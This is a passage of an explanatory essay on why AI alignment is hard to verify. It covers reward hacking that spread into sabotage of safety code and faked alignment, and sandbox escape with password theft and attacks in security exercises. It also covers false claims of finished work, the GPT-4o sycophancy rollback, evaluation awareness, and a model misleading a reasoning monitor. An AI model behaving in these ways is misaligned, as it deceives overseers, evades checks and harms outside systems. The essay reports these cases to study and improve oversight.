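Tang, Anand and Paulo's *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts part of this. Using models with only 160 million parameters, they obtained transfer even when they retrained the whole model. They also found it between models with different starting points, training data and designs, though it was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any comparison student, typically by 35 percentage points. When the models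 had different starting points and saw their training data in a different order, 19 per cent did, typically by less than one point. But the largest gain in that second group was 61 points, so a rule against pairing related models as teacher and student would lower the risk without removing it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also describes the effect as most consistent between models of the same origin, and cites work in which it passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions.

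Tang and colleagues also found that the frequencies of the teacher's numbers carry some of the signal. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained in the smaller models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in a larger family of models. Someone who compared these frequencies with an ordinary model's could see that something had changed, but would still have to work out that the change meant a preference for bears.

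In their second method, the student wrote the training text by continuing ordinary documents, and the teacher supplied only the probabilities of each next word. The preference still passed to the student, although the researchers had removed every passage that mentioned the animal. A reviewer who read all of this text would have been reading the student's writing, not the teacher's.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies such traits after training from the change in the student's parameters, without using the training data. It is too early to say whether this works on a large model that has acquired many traits at once.

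### Learning to cheat on programming tasks

Companies also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and an automatic score rewards success. An environment is a task together with its scoring program. If the scoring has a loophole, the model may learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat in training. They told a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in real programming environments that allowed them. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that when the model learned to cheat, misbehaviour rose sharply on all of the team's tests. The model reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned, though nobody had trained it to deceive. When researchers asked it to help write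 code for a safety study, it deliberately weakened the work in 12 per cent of attempts.

The researchers then gave the model the usual training on human approval. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, this made it look aligned in chat, but it remained misaligned in programming work. Anthropic's production models had a related gap. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* explains that Claude 4's alignment training was almost entirely chat and contained no examples of a model using tools. That had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat.

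A typical loophole is easy to see in the code. The scoring program runs tests on a solution, and a solution that exits before the first test counts as having passed. An engineer who spotted this would expect the model to learn to exit early. She would have no reason from the code to expect it to sabotage safety research, and a chat test would have reassured her.

The remedy's effect is just as hard to predict from reading it. The researchers found that a line in the training prompt forbidding cheating made the wider misbehaviour much worse, while a line permitting it, which they call inoculation prompting, made the misbehaviour much rarer. A reviewer comparing the two lines would surely have approved the one that forbade cheating. The researchers' explanation is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to associate cheating with being a bad actor.

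Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result outside Anthropic. They gave 103 programming problems to the model Llama-3.3-70B, with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. The model became more misaligned in runs where it learned to cheat, but not in the others. When it had permission to cheat, its misalignment was about the same as that of models that never cheated. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from permission in another replication, so whether it helps may depend on the model.

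Anthropic ran a much larger follow-up, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's own environments with known loopholes. In simulated security exercises, the model broke out of its isolated computer, stole passwords and attacked outside companies to get an answer key. Before this training, it never made unauthorised attacks. Yet the trained model appeared aligned wherever there was no clear grader to satisfy. The researchers wrote that it was very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that anything was wrong, although they knew exactly how they had trained it.

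### The GPT-4o update

The researchers in all these experiments set out to produce the effect, but OpenAI produced one unintentionally. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it started withdrawing within days. The new model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the update passed review.

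The update combined several changes. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which resembles the short-answer reward in the training recipe we have been following. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

Checking changes one at a time can miss problems that appear only when changes are combined. Ten proposals take ten individual checks, but they form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. No company can test them all, so companies test the final combination. This catches a problem only if the tests measure what went wrong.

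| Check before release | What OpenAI found | Why it did not stop the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | Results generally looked good | None of the release tests measured flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model | Flattery is pleasant, and the trial measured what users liked |
| Expert testers | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off | Nobody named flattery, and some worried more about tone |

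OpenAI's measurements were good, but there was also a vague unease about the update. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Public tests for flattery had existed for at least two years, and OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but this work was not part of the release process.

Of all the checks, only the expert testers noticed a problem. OpenAI has since promised to block releases based on such judgements, even when the measurements look good. That is reasonable in this case, but a rule that lets any unease stop a release will also stop some good ones, and OpenAI has published no figures on how often testers feel uneasy about harmless updates.

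### Errors that companies noticed late

Other companies have described similar surprises. Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) reports that Anthropic, where he then worked, found a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. After Anthropic removed it, the model was much less aware of being tested and much less misaligned. Leike did not describe the data or give figures, so outsiders can't tell whether a careful reader would have noticed anything odd. Such a dataset is especially harmful because it makes later tests of the model harder to trust. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being graded as ordinary capabilities training went on.

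Anthropic's largest disclosure is *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026 the company discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April the company stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for loopholes, broken tasks or faulty settings.

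Anthropic was by then producing environments faster than it could check them. Automatic monitors flagged suspicious ones for human reviewers, who sometimes wrongly dismissed the warnings. Christiano's argument that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody points it out depends on reviewers having time to look, and these reviewers had a growing queue.

Anthropic and OpenAI also each made a mistake that weakened one of their own checks. Both try not to reward or penalise a model's written reasoning, because Baker and colleagues' experiment showed that a model trained on its reasoning in this way can learn to hide its intention to cheat. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Anthropic's scoring programs had seen the reasoning in 8 per cent of training episodes for three Claude models, and OpenAI found a similar error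 in the training of several released models when it built a tool to look for it. OpenAI presented evidence that the error did not make the reasoning less informative. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Anthropic had already corrected a smaller error of this kind in one of the same models, and that the larger one went unnoticed for a long time.

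A wrong setting like this is an ordinary software fault, and a program can find every instance of it. Problems are harder to catch when they come from a reward that works as designed. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how its models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company had trained a "Nerdy" personality with a reward that happened to favour such metaphors. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5 per cent of answers but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. Nerdy answers therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers, and counting words separately for each personality would have exposed the source. But nobody had a reason to count that particular word, and the habit spread to the other personalities and grew over several generations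 of models. This habit was harmless, but a harmful one could spread in the same way.

### The rule of three

Even a well-chosen test may miss a rare fault, as with the reviewer who sampled 300 clean answers. The same calculation works for any number of trials. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3, so after *n* clean trials a reviewer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

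To estimate the cost, we can assume that producing and grading one chat answer costs one cent, and that an agent works on a task for ten hours at $4 an hour, the price in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate ruled out | Cost for chat answers | Cost for ten-hour agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | $3 | $12,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | $300 | $1.2 million |
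| 3,000,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | $30,000 | $120 million |

Ruling out a one-in-a-million failure is feasible for short answers but not for long tasks. The grader also has to be accurate. If it misses half of all failures, the reviewer needs six million clean trials instead of three million. If it wrongly flags one answer in a thousand, three million trials produce 3,000 false alarms, which would take a person 250 hours to check at five minutes each.

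The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use. If none of the test questions contains the trigger phrase, we can't tell from three million clean answers how Betley's model behaves when the phrase is present.

Whether a test finds a problem can depend heavily on which trials it includes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. A wrong setting had left the exercises connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 similar runs would have contained no break-in about 96 per cent of the time. The search missed a fourth incident from January, which Anthropic found in August.

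Anthropic later built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took severely harmful actions in roughly 80 per cent of runs, so two runs would have had a 96 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Anthropic had not built the exercise earlier because nobody had thought of one with no permitted solution and mixed evidence about whether it was real. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Anthropic also looked for the cause in training and found no single one, so even with the full record it could not name a change that a reviewer should have refused.

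### Effects that take time

Some effects of a training change appear only after the reviewer has to decide. Jose and Stastny tried to protect a model by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. By nearly every measure this worked. The model described reward hacking favourably, kept to that view under hostile questioning and approved of examples of its own cheating. But after the researchers trained it on the exploitable programming problems, they found that the documents had made it more misaligned. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their misalignment scale, where higher is worse, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents.

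The one early sign was that the documents alone had raised the score on one of the misalignment tests. But questioning the model at that stage could not have shown how it would respond to the next stage, and the only way to find out was to run it. That took 24 training steps in this experiment, but in a company's pipeline the next stage may be the whole of post-training, and the later stages may not have been designed when the reviewer signs off.

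Benefits can disappear in the same way. Jose and Stastny cite a 2026 study by Korbak and colleagues, in which the effects of early alignment training often did not persist through later training. If a reviewer approves such a change because the model behaves better today, later training may remove the improvement before release.

Other effects develop in the people who use the model. After the GPT-4o withdrawal, OpenAI wrote that flattery can raise concerns about mental health and emotional reliance, and that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Adding testers does not reveal these effects sooner, because they depend on how long each person uses the model.

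Suppose a harmful habit takes three months to become visible and the company adopts one change a week. By the time anyone notices, about 13 changes have gone in, and any of them might be responsible. To measure the effect of each change, the company could keep a group of users on the old version for three months, but it would need many such groups at once. The main drawback of checking here is the delay, and a company racing its rivals has strong reasons not to wait.

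### Releasing in stages

However, people did find these effects, usually with simple tests once they knew what to look for. Eight questions exposed emergent misalignment, and one question about animals exposed subliminal learning. Each discovery also adds a test that every later proposal has to pass. OpenAI now checks for flattery before a release, and Anthropic has added exercises like the one in which Mythos 5 failed.

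A company can also limit the damage from a miss by releasing a change to a few users first and keeping the old version ready. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million, so a release to 1 per cent would reach five million people. If each asks ten questions a week, a one-in-a-million fault will occur about 50 times in that week. Tests before release could not supply so many realistic trials so easily. OpenAI noticed the flattery within about two days of the full release and reduced it by changing the system prompt on the Sunday night. Restoring the old model took about 24 hours. For a fault of that kind, a quick reversal may protect users better than weeks of testing.

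Seeing a fault occur helps only if somebody recognises it as a fault. OpenAI's trial with a small number of users was already a staged release, and its results favoured the update because users liked being flattered. If OpenAI had held the update at 1 per cent for longer and looked at the same measurements, it would have exposed fewer people but might have reached the same decision. The new "alpha" phase, in which volunteers will try some models and comment on them before release, also depends on volunteers noticing the problem and disliking it.

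Restoring an old model also doesn't undo what the new one has done. In its incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and it used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. This happened during testing, before a staged release would have begun. Companies are trying to react faster to such events. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and to pause the work automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. That limits how long an agent can do damage if the monitor recognises the activity. A monitor that Anthropic tested, which reads models' reasoning, failed to flag the Mythos 5 incident because the model's claims to be in a simulation misled it.

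A training change gets harder to reverse the longer a company waits. Anthropic could discard three days of Mythos Preview's training because it had kept a copy of the model from before the unwanted behavior appeared. If a company discovers a fault after a year, it may already have used the faulty model to write training data, grade other models' answers and propose changes to its successors. The experiments with number lists suggest that deleting the faulty model would not be enough. Its successors might have acquired the fault from data that looks clean, so the company would have to test each successor for the fault or retrain it.

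## Claims that a model is aligned

In the training-recipe example, the hardest claim to check was "no loss elsewhere". The most serious loss a checker could miss is that the new model no longer acts as people intend. Any company that releases a model has to decide whether the model is aligned, and AI agents do more and more of the research behind that decision.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute argue that alignment research done by AI agents could lead people to approve a dangerous model even if none of the agents meant any harm.

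### How well-meant research could approve an unsafe model

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess the next. For example, agents of generation 5 study the alignment of generation 6. People combine the results into an overall safety assessment, with an estimate of the probability that generation 6 isn't scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, generation 6 is put to work and helps to assess generation 7.

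This plan fails if an early agent is already scheming and sabotages the research. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align the next generation, although people would then know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside, so their argument doesn't depend on the disputed prediction that AI systems will plot against people. They do allow for agents that cut corners, since an agent can cheat on a test without having a hidden objective.

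Research tasks can be crisp, such as proving a theorem, or fuzzy, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though few people could write down a rule for it. On hard-to-supervise tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Averaging more reviewers' opinions reduces random errors but not an error they all share. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, so polling more of them would not have corrected the error.

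Many tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise because researchers can't measure the alignment of an advanced system directly. That would require giving the system a real chance to cause serious harm and seeing whether it took the chance. Instead, they use proxies such as honesty tests, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, readings of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the real system.

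Suppose the agent in our example reports that the new model answers 98 per cent of the questions on an honesty test honestly, up from 97. A reviewer can confirm both numbers. But she also wants to know whether the model would be honest if it had a reason to lie and nobody could find out, and there is no answer key for that. Capabilities research needs fewer such judgements, because a coding score measures something fairly close to what the company wants.

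### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

Human alignment researchers also make mistakes that their reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues expect reviewers to have more trouble with AI agents' mistakes, for five reasons.

Developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that survive tend to be those that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which would let the model under test detect that it is being tested. AI-written studies are more alike than human ones, since the agents share weights, training data and training methods. There are also more of them, so reviewers have less time to check each one and more connections between them to miss. A method for aligning a system far more capable than people may rely on ideas that people can't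 follow, in which case nobody could find its mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures as evidence that current models already produce flawed work. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Models can't succeed honestly at such tasks, so the rates for ordinary work may be much lower. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that people can catch many of these errors fairly easily today. The figures are therefore evidence that models misreport their work under pressure, but not that reviewers can't detect it.

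Some of the five reasons have more evidence behind them than others. Wen and colleagues showed in a 2024 experiment that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers more convincing, and the backlog of unchecked environments at Anthropic shows the effect of volume. But nobody has yet had to approve an alignment method that no human could follow.

A higher miss rate matters less if the agents make fewer mistakes, but that advantage can disappear if they also produce much more work. Suppose a human team's papers contain 100 mistakes and reviewers miss 40 of them, while the same amount of work by agents contains 20 and reviewers miss 16. If the agents write ten times as much, 160 unnoticed mistakes go into the safety assessment instead of 40.

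### Ten studies with a shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. If all ten assume the same false theory of how models behave, their combined evidence is much weaker than it seems.

As a made-up example, suppose each study runs a test that a safe model passes 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 45 per cent. One pass then favours "safe" by 2 to 1. If the studies are independent, these ratios multiply, so ten passes favour "safe" by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

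Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an assumption behind all ten tests is false, and that in this case an unsafe model also passes each test 90 per cent of the time. The probability of ten passes is then

- for a safe model: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349
- for an unsafe model: 0.8 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.070

The evidence favors the model being safe by only about 5 to 1. If the reviewer began by thinking the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, she should now put the risk that it is unsafe at about 1 in 6. If the studies had been independent, the risk would have been about 1 in 1,000.

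| Studies passed | Odds for "safe" if independent | Odds for "safe" with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 4.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 20 | about 1 million to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

More studies of the same kind cannot raise the odds above 5 to 1, because that limit depends only on the 20 per cent chance that the assumption is false. One further study that doesn't rely on the assumption would double the odds to 10 to 1. Testing the assumption itself would help more. If testing reduced the chance that it is false to 2 per cent, the original ten passes would favour "safe" by about 48 to 1.

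She can do this only if she knows what the assumption is. Two papers that use the same technique for reading a model's internal activity are obviously connected, but other connections are hidden in the agents' shared training or the reviewers' shared biases. Comparing papers in pairs may not reveal these. For example, if two people each toss a fair coin and a third person records whether the results match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third.

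This problem also affects debate and other methods that break a question into parts for people to judge. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody has fully described, and Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing methods can combine them reliably.

### Whether a mistaken approval can be corrected

In most sciences, later work corrects earlier mistakes. The Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to give up the aether. Fields whose hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology, correct themselves less reliably. Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment researchers can't rely on this process at all, because a mistaken approval puts a misaligned system into use before anyone finds the mistake. That system may then do catastrophic harm, and it also helps to assess its successor.

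Some researchers disagree. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that developers "can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks no single model will gain a decisive advantage, because progress has been smooth and new models are expensive to build.

Experience so far supports his view. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic built new tests after its models broke into real systems, as the previous section described. But those models did limited damage and did not hide what they were doing from later investigators. Nobody can safely run an experiment to find out whether people could recover from a mistake about a much more capable system.

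### How much of alignment research people can judge

Jan Leike, who by January 2026 was leading Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he had never been more optimistic about alignment. His main evidence was automated auditing. Researchers give an AI auditor a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and the auditor tries to make the model under test misbehave. Another model then grades the conversation. Leike called this measure very imperfect but the best available. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot over six months of 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.5.

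He argued that researchers can now measure progress in many areas. For example, they can score weak-to-strong supervision by the performance gap recovered, and use automated attacks to test the safeguards that contain a misaligned model. His goal is still an automated alignment researcher, as in 2022, but it now has to be as good as people at the work and trusted to do it well. He thinks people will be able to read and understand its work because alignment research is their own field.

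Leike also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although his team's oversight work had focused on them for much of 2025. He didn't know why, but guessed that the fuzzy tasks with known answers don't benefit from a model's extra reasoning. He suggested making up for an agent's poor judgement by letting it try many ideas and then replicating the most interesting results many times.

Repeating an experiment shows whether a result was luck, but it doesn't help if the agents misinterpret the result, because copies of one model will tend to make the same mistake. A reader commenting on Leike's post made a similar objection, arguing that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field staffed by one model loses that protection. The reader added that even a routine programming job involves dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and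 which patterns to report, so reviewers can't separate the judgements from the rest of the work and check them on their own.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it.

| Carlsmith's category | How people judge the work | Example from alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Number go up | A measured score improves | Lowering a model's rate of cheating |
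| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Showing that training on insecure code makes a model misaligned |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Identifying new dangers, or planning an overall strategy |

People have a strong record of judging the first two kinds and a weak record of judging the third, which also includes philosophy and predictions about the distant future. The successes of Chen and colleagues' agents are of the first kind. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about the second kind too, since researchers can experiment on a model's behaviour and internal activity at the speed of a computer, and have much better access to a model than neuroscientists have to a brain.

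Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For instance, researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who overlook them, and test whether AI assistance helps them notice the mistakes. He regards a safety assessment as partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

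He also points out that people judge work partly by what they know about its source. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent and she doubts that Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same details would prove very little. Likewise, the more capable an agent is, the less a reviewer learns from the carefulness of its report, unless she has other reasons to trust the agent.

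Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, thinks most current models are well aligned but still expects serious difficulty. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he describes two problems. The first is overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, which he says developers haven't yet had to do because people can still understand what the models are doing. The second is making sure a model behaves well in situations nobody can check. Developers have so far met this problem only in an easy form, because misaligned models have stated their intentions in their written reasoning.

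Hubinger worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because such training rewards gathering resources and influence. In early 2024 he gave this a 20 to 25 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophic problem, and in 2025 he wrote that developers had barely begun such training. Misalignment may be getting harder to detect, since ordinary tests barely revealed the misalignment that Qi and colleagues had deliberately produced in a Claude model.

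Leike and Hubinger differ mostly in emphasis. Leike also describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" and calls the alignment of superintelligence unsolved, and Hubinger also wants to automate alignment research. Hubinger puts more weight on people working on the hard problems now, partly because a race between companies might leave automated researchers little time to work on them. Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. agree that a safety assessment requires judgement that experiments can't replace.

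The factual disagreement is about whether people who can read an agent's research can also judge it. Leike thinks they can if the agent is at human level. Bowkis and colleagues think that on hard-to-supervise tasks people misjudge even each other's work. The studies of human reviewers support this, since the reviewers understood the papers but missed most of the planted errors. However, Leike's argument doesn't require perfect reviewers. If an agent made the same mistakes as a human researcher, and reviewers missed the same share of them, delegating to it would be no worse than employing the human and would be much faster. The question is then whether agents' mistakes are harder to spot than humans'. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could help settle this, in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and another looks for them with the help of agents.

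### Audits with a known answer

Researchers can test an alignment check by training a fault into a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In one 2025 exercise, three of four human teams found a hidden objective connected with reward hacking. In another exercise, auditors who could use only a model's inputs and outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

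Anthropic has also built AI agents to do this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one that holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours. Another agent writes new tests, and 88 per cent of them measured what they were supposed to.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment of this kind, *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used four training methods for each behaviour, which gave 56 models, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the hidden behaviour was right.

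| What the investigator could use, besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | Conversation | 35.5% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Conversation | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | The model's internals | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the model to continue as plain text | Raw input, without the chat format | 58.0% |

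The helper model was the best tool overall, and two of its close relatives also succeeded more than 50 per cent of the time. Tools that read or changed a model's internal activity improved results on some models and worsened them on others. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

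The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the researchers had then penalised them for confessing. Outsiders rarely know how a company's model acquired a fault, so they can't tell which of these success rates applies to it.

Sheshadri and colleagues explain why useful evidence often didn't help. The investigator could easily confirm a suspicion but had trouble forming the right one. One model grew increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the test summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A tool that reads internal activity pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

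When a company claims that its model has no hidden faults, an auditor has to think up faults the model might have, which is closer to producing research than to checking it.

A real audit is harder than these tests in some ways. The investigator knew there was a planted behaviour to find, and every model had one, so the experiment doesn't show how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults from such narrow training may be easier to find than faults that develop gradually. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator with more time would probably do better.

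An audit that finds nothing still leaves a lot of doubt, even if the audit has a good success rate. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden fault, and that the audit never reports a fault in a harmless model. If the audit finds 58 per cent of faults, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. If it finds 22.2 per cent, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent.

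### Tests that the model recognises

Audits and other tests are even weaker evidence if the model can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed that leading models could often distinguish transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of alignment if the model recognises that it is being tested. By the rule of three, 300 clean test conversations suggest that the model misbehaves in fewer than 1 per cent of such tests. But if the model recognises 95 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those, only a twentieth of its misbehaviour shows up, and the true rate in ordinary use could be as high as 20 per cent. With 3,000 clean tests of the same kind, a checker who knew the recognition rate could lower this bound to 2 per cent. If the model recognises every test, running more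 of them does not lower the bound.

A model can behave differently in tests without plotting to. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a model that adapts its behaviour to tests to serve its own ends from one that has merely learned habits that apply to text that looks like a test. Both behave the same way during the tests, so a reviewer can't tell from the results which one she has. Any systematic difference between tests and ordinary use, such as tidier prompts, is enough for a model's behaviour to differ, even if the model isn't certain that it is in a test.

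*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic document from the same year, which reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a leading model's alignment. The model said it was being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The evaluator could see the problem only because the model mentioned it, and a model that recognised the tests without saying so would have looked better.

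Researchers can try to reduce a model's awareness that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues (2025) changed a model's internal activity so that it behaved more as it would in ordinary use. Leike reported that Anthropic used similar access to its models' internals to estimate the effect of this awareness, and his best guess was that the effect was minor compared with the progress he described. Hubinger argues for examining a model's internals because a more capable model can act more convincingly in a test, but it isn't clear that it gets better at not thinking about the test. His argument is plausible, but the methods are not yet reliable. In *AuditBench*, steering models towards honesty made some of them falsely admit to misbehaviour.

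### Safety cases

Other industries use safety cases to support claims about safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to state its claims, the evidence for each part of them and what that evidence assumes. For the ten studies above, that would mean writing down their shared assumption so that a reviewer could challenge it. It wouldn't reveal an assumption the developer hadn't noticed.

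On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

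The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines for developers. Under these guidelines, developers should check training data with agents and by hand, avoid rewarding cheating, and keep agents' records in storage that nobody can alter. They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set a level that blocks further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the model inside or outside the company.

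OpenAI confirmed the same day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of its alignment results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

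The decision shows that current tests can find serious faults and that a company will sometimes act on them. But passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that by July, OpenAI had seen a long-running model fail during internal use in ways that its pre-deployment tests had not captured.

By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. But OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". During training it relies heavily on containment instead. It runs its leading models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

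Containment is easier to check than alignment because whether a model has reached the internet is a well-defined question. Checking it still isn't easy, since showing that a model has no way out means ruling out every possible route. In September, for example, an agent found a gap in OpenAI's restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Containment also matters less once customers are using a model, because the model then needs access to their files and tools. OpenAI says that alignment and other controls become more important at that stage, so the claim that is hardest to check matters more as more people use the model.

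Outsiders can confirm few of these claims. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026 that much of the testing still happens inside the companies that build the models. Outside evaluators can run their own tests and report faults, but they usually depend on the company for access to a model's internals and training records. OpenAI names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as the two reviewers of its decisions.
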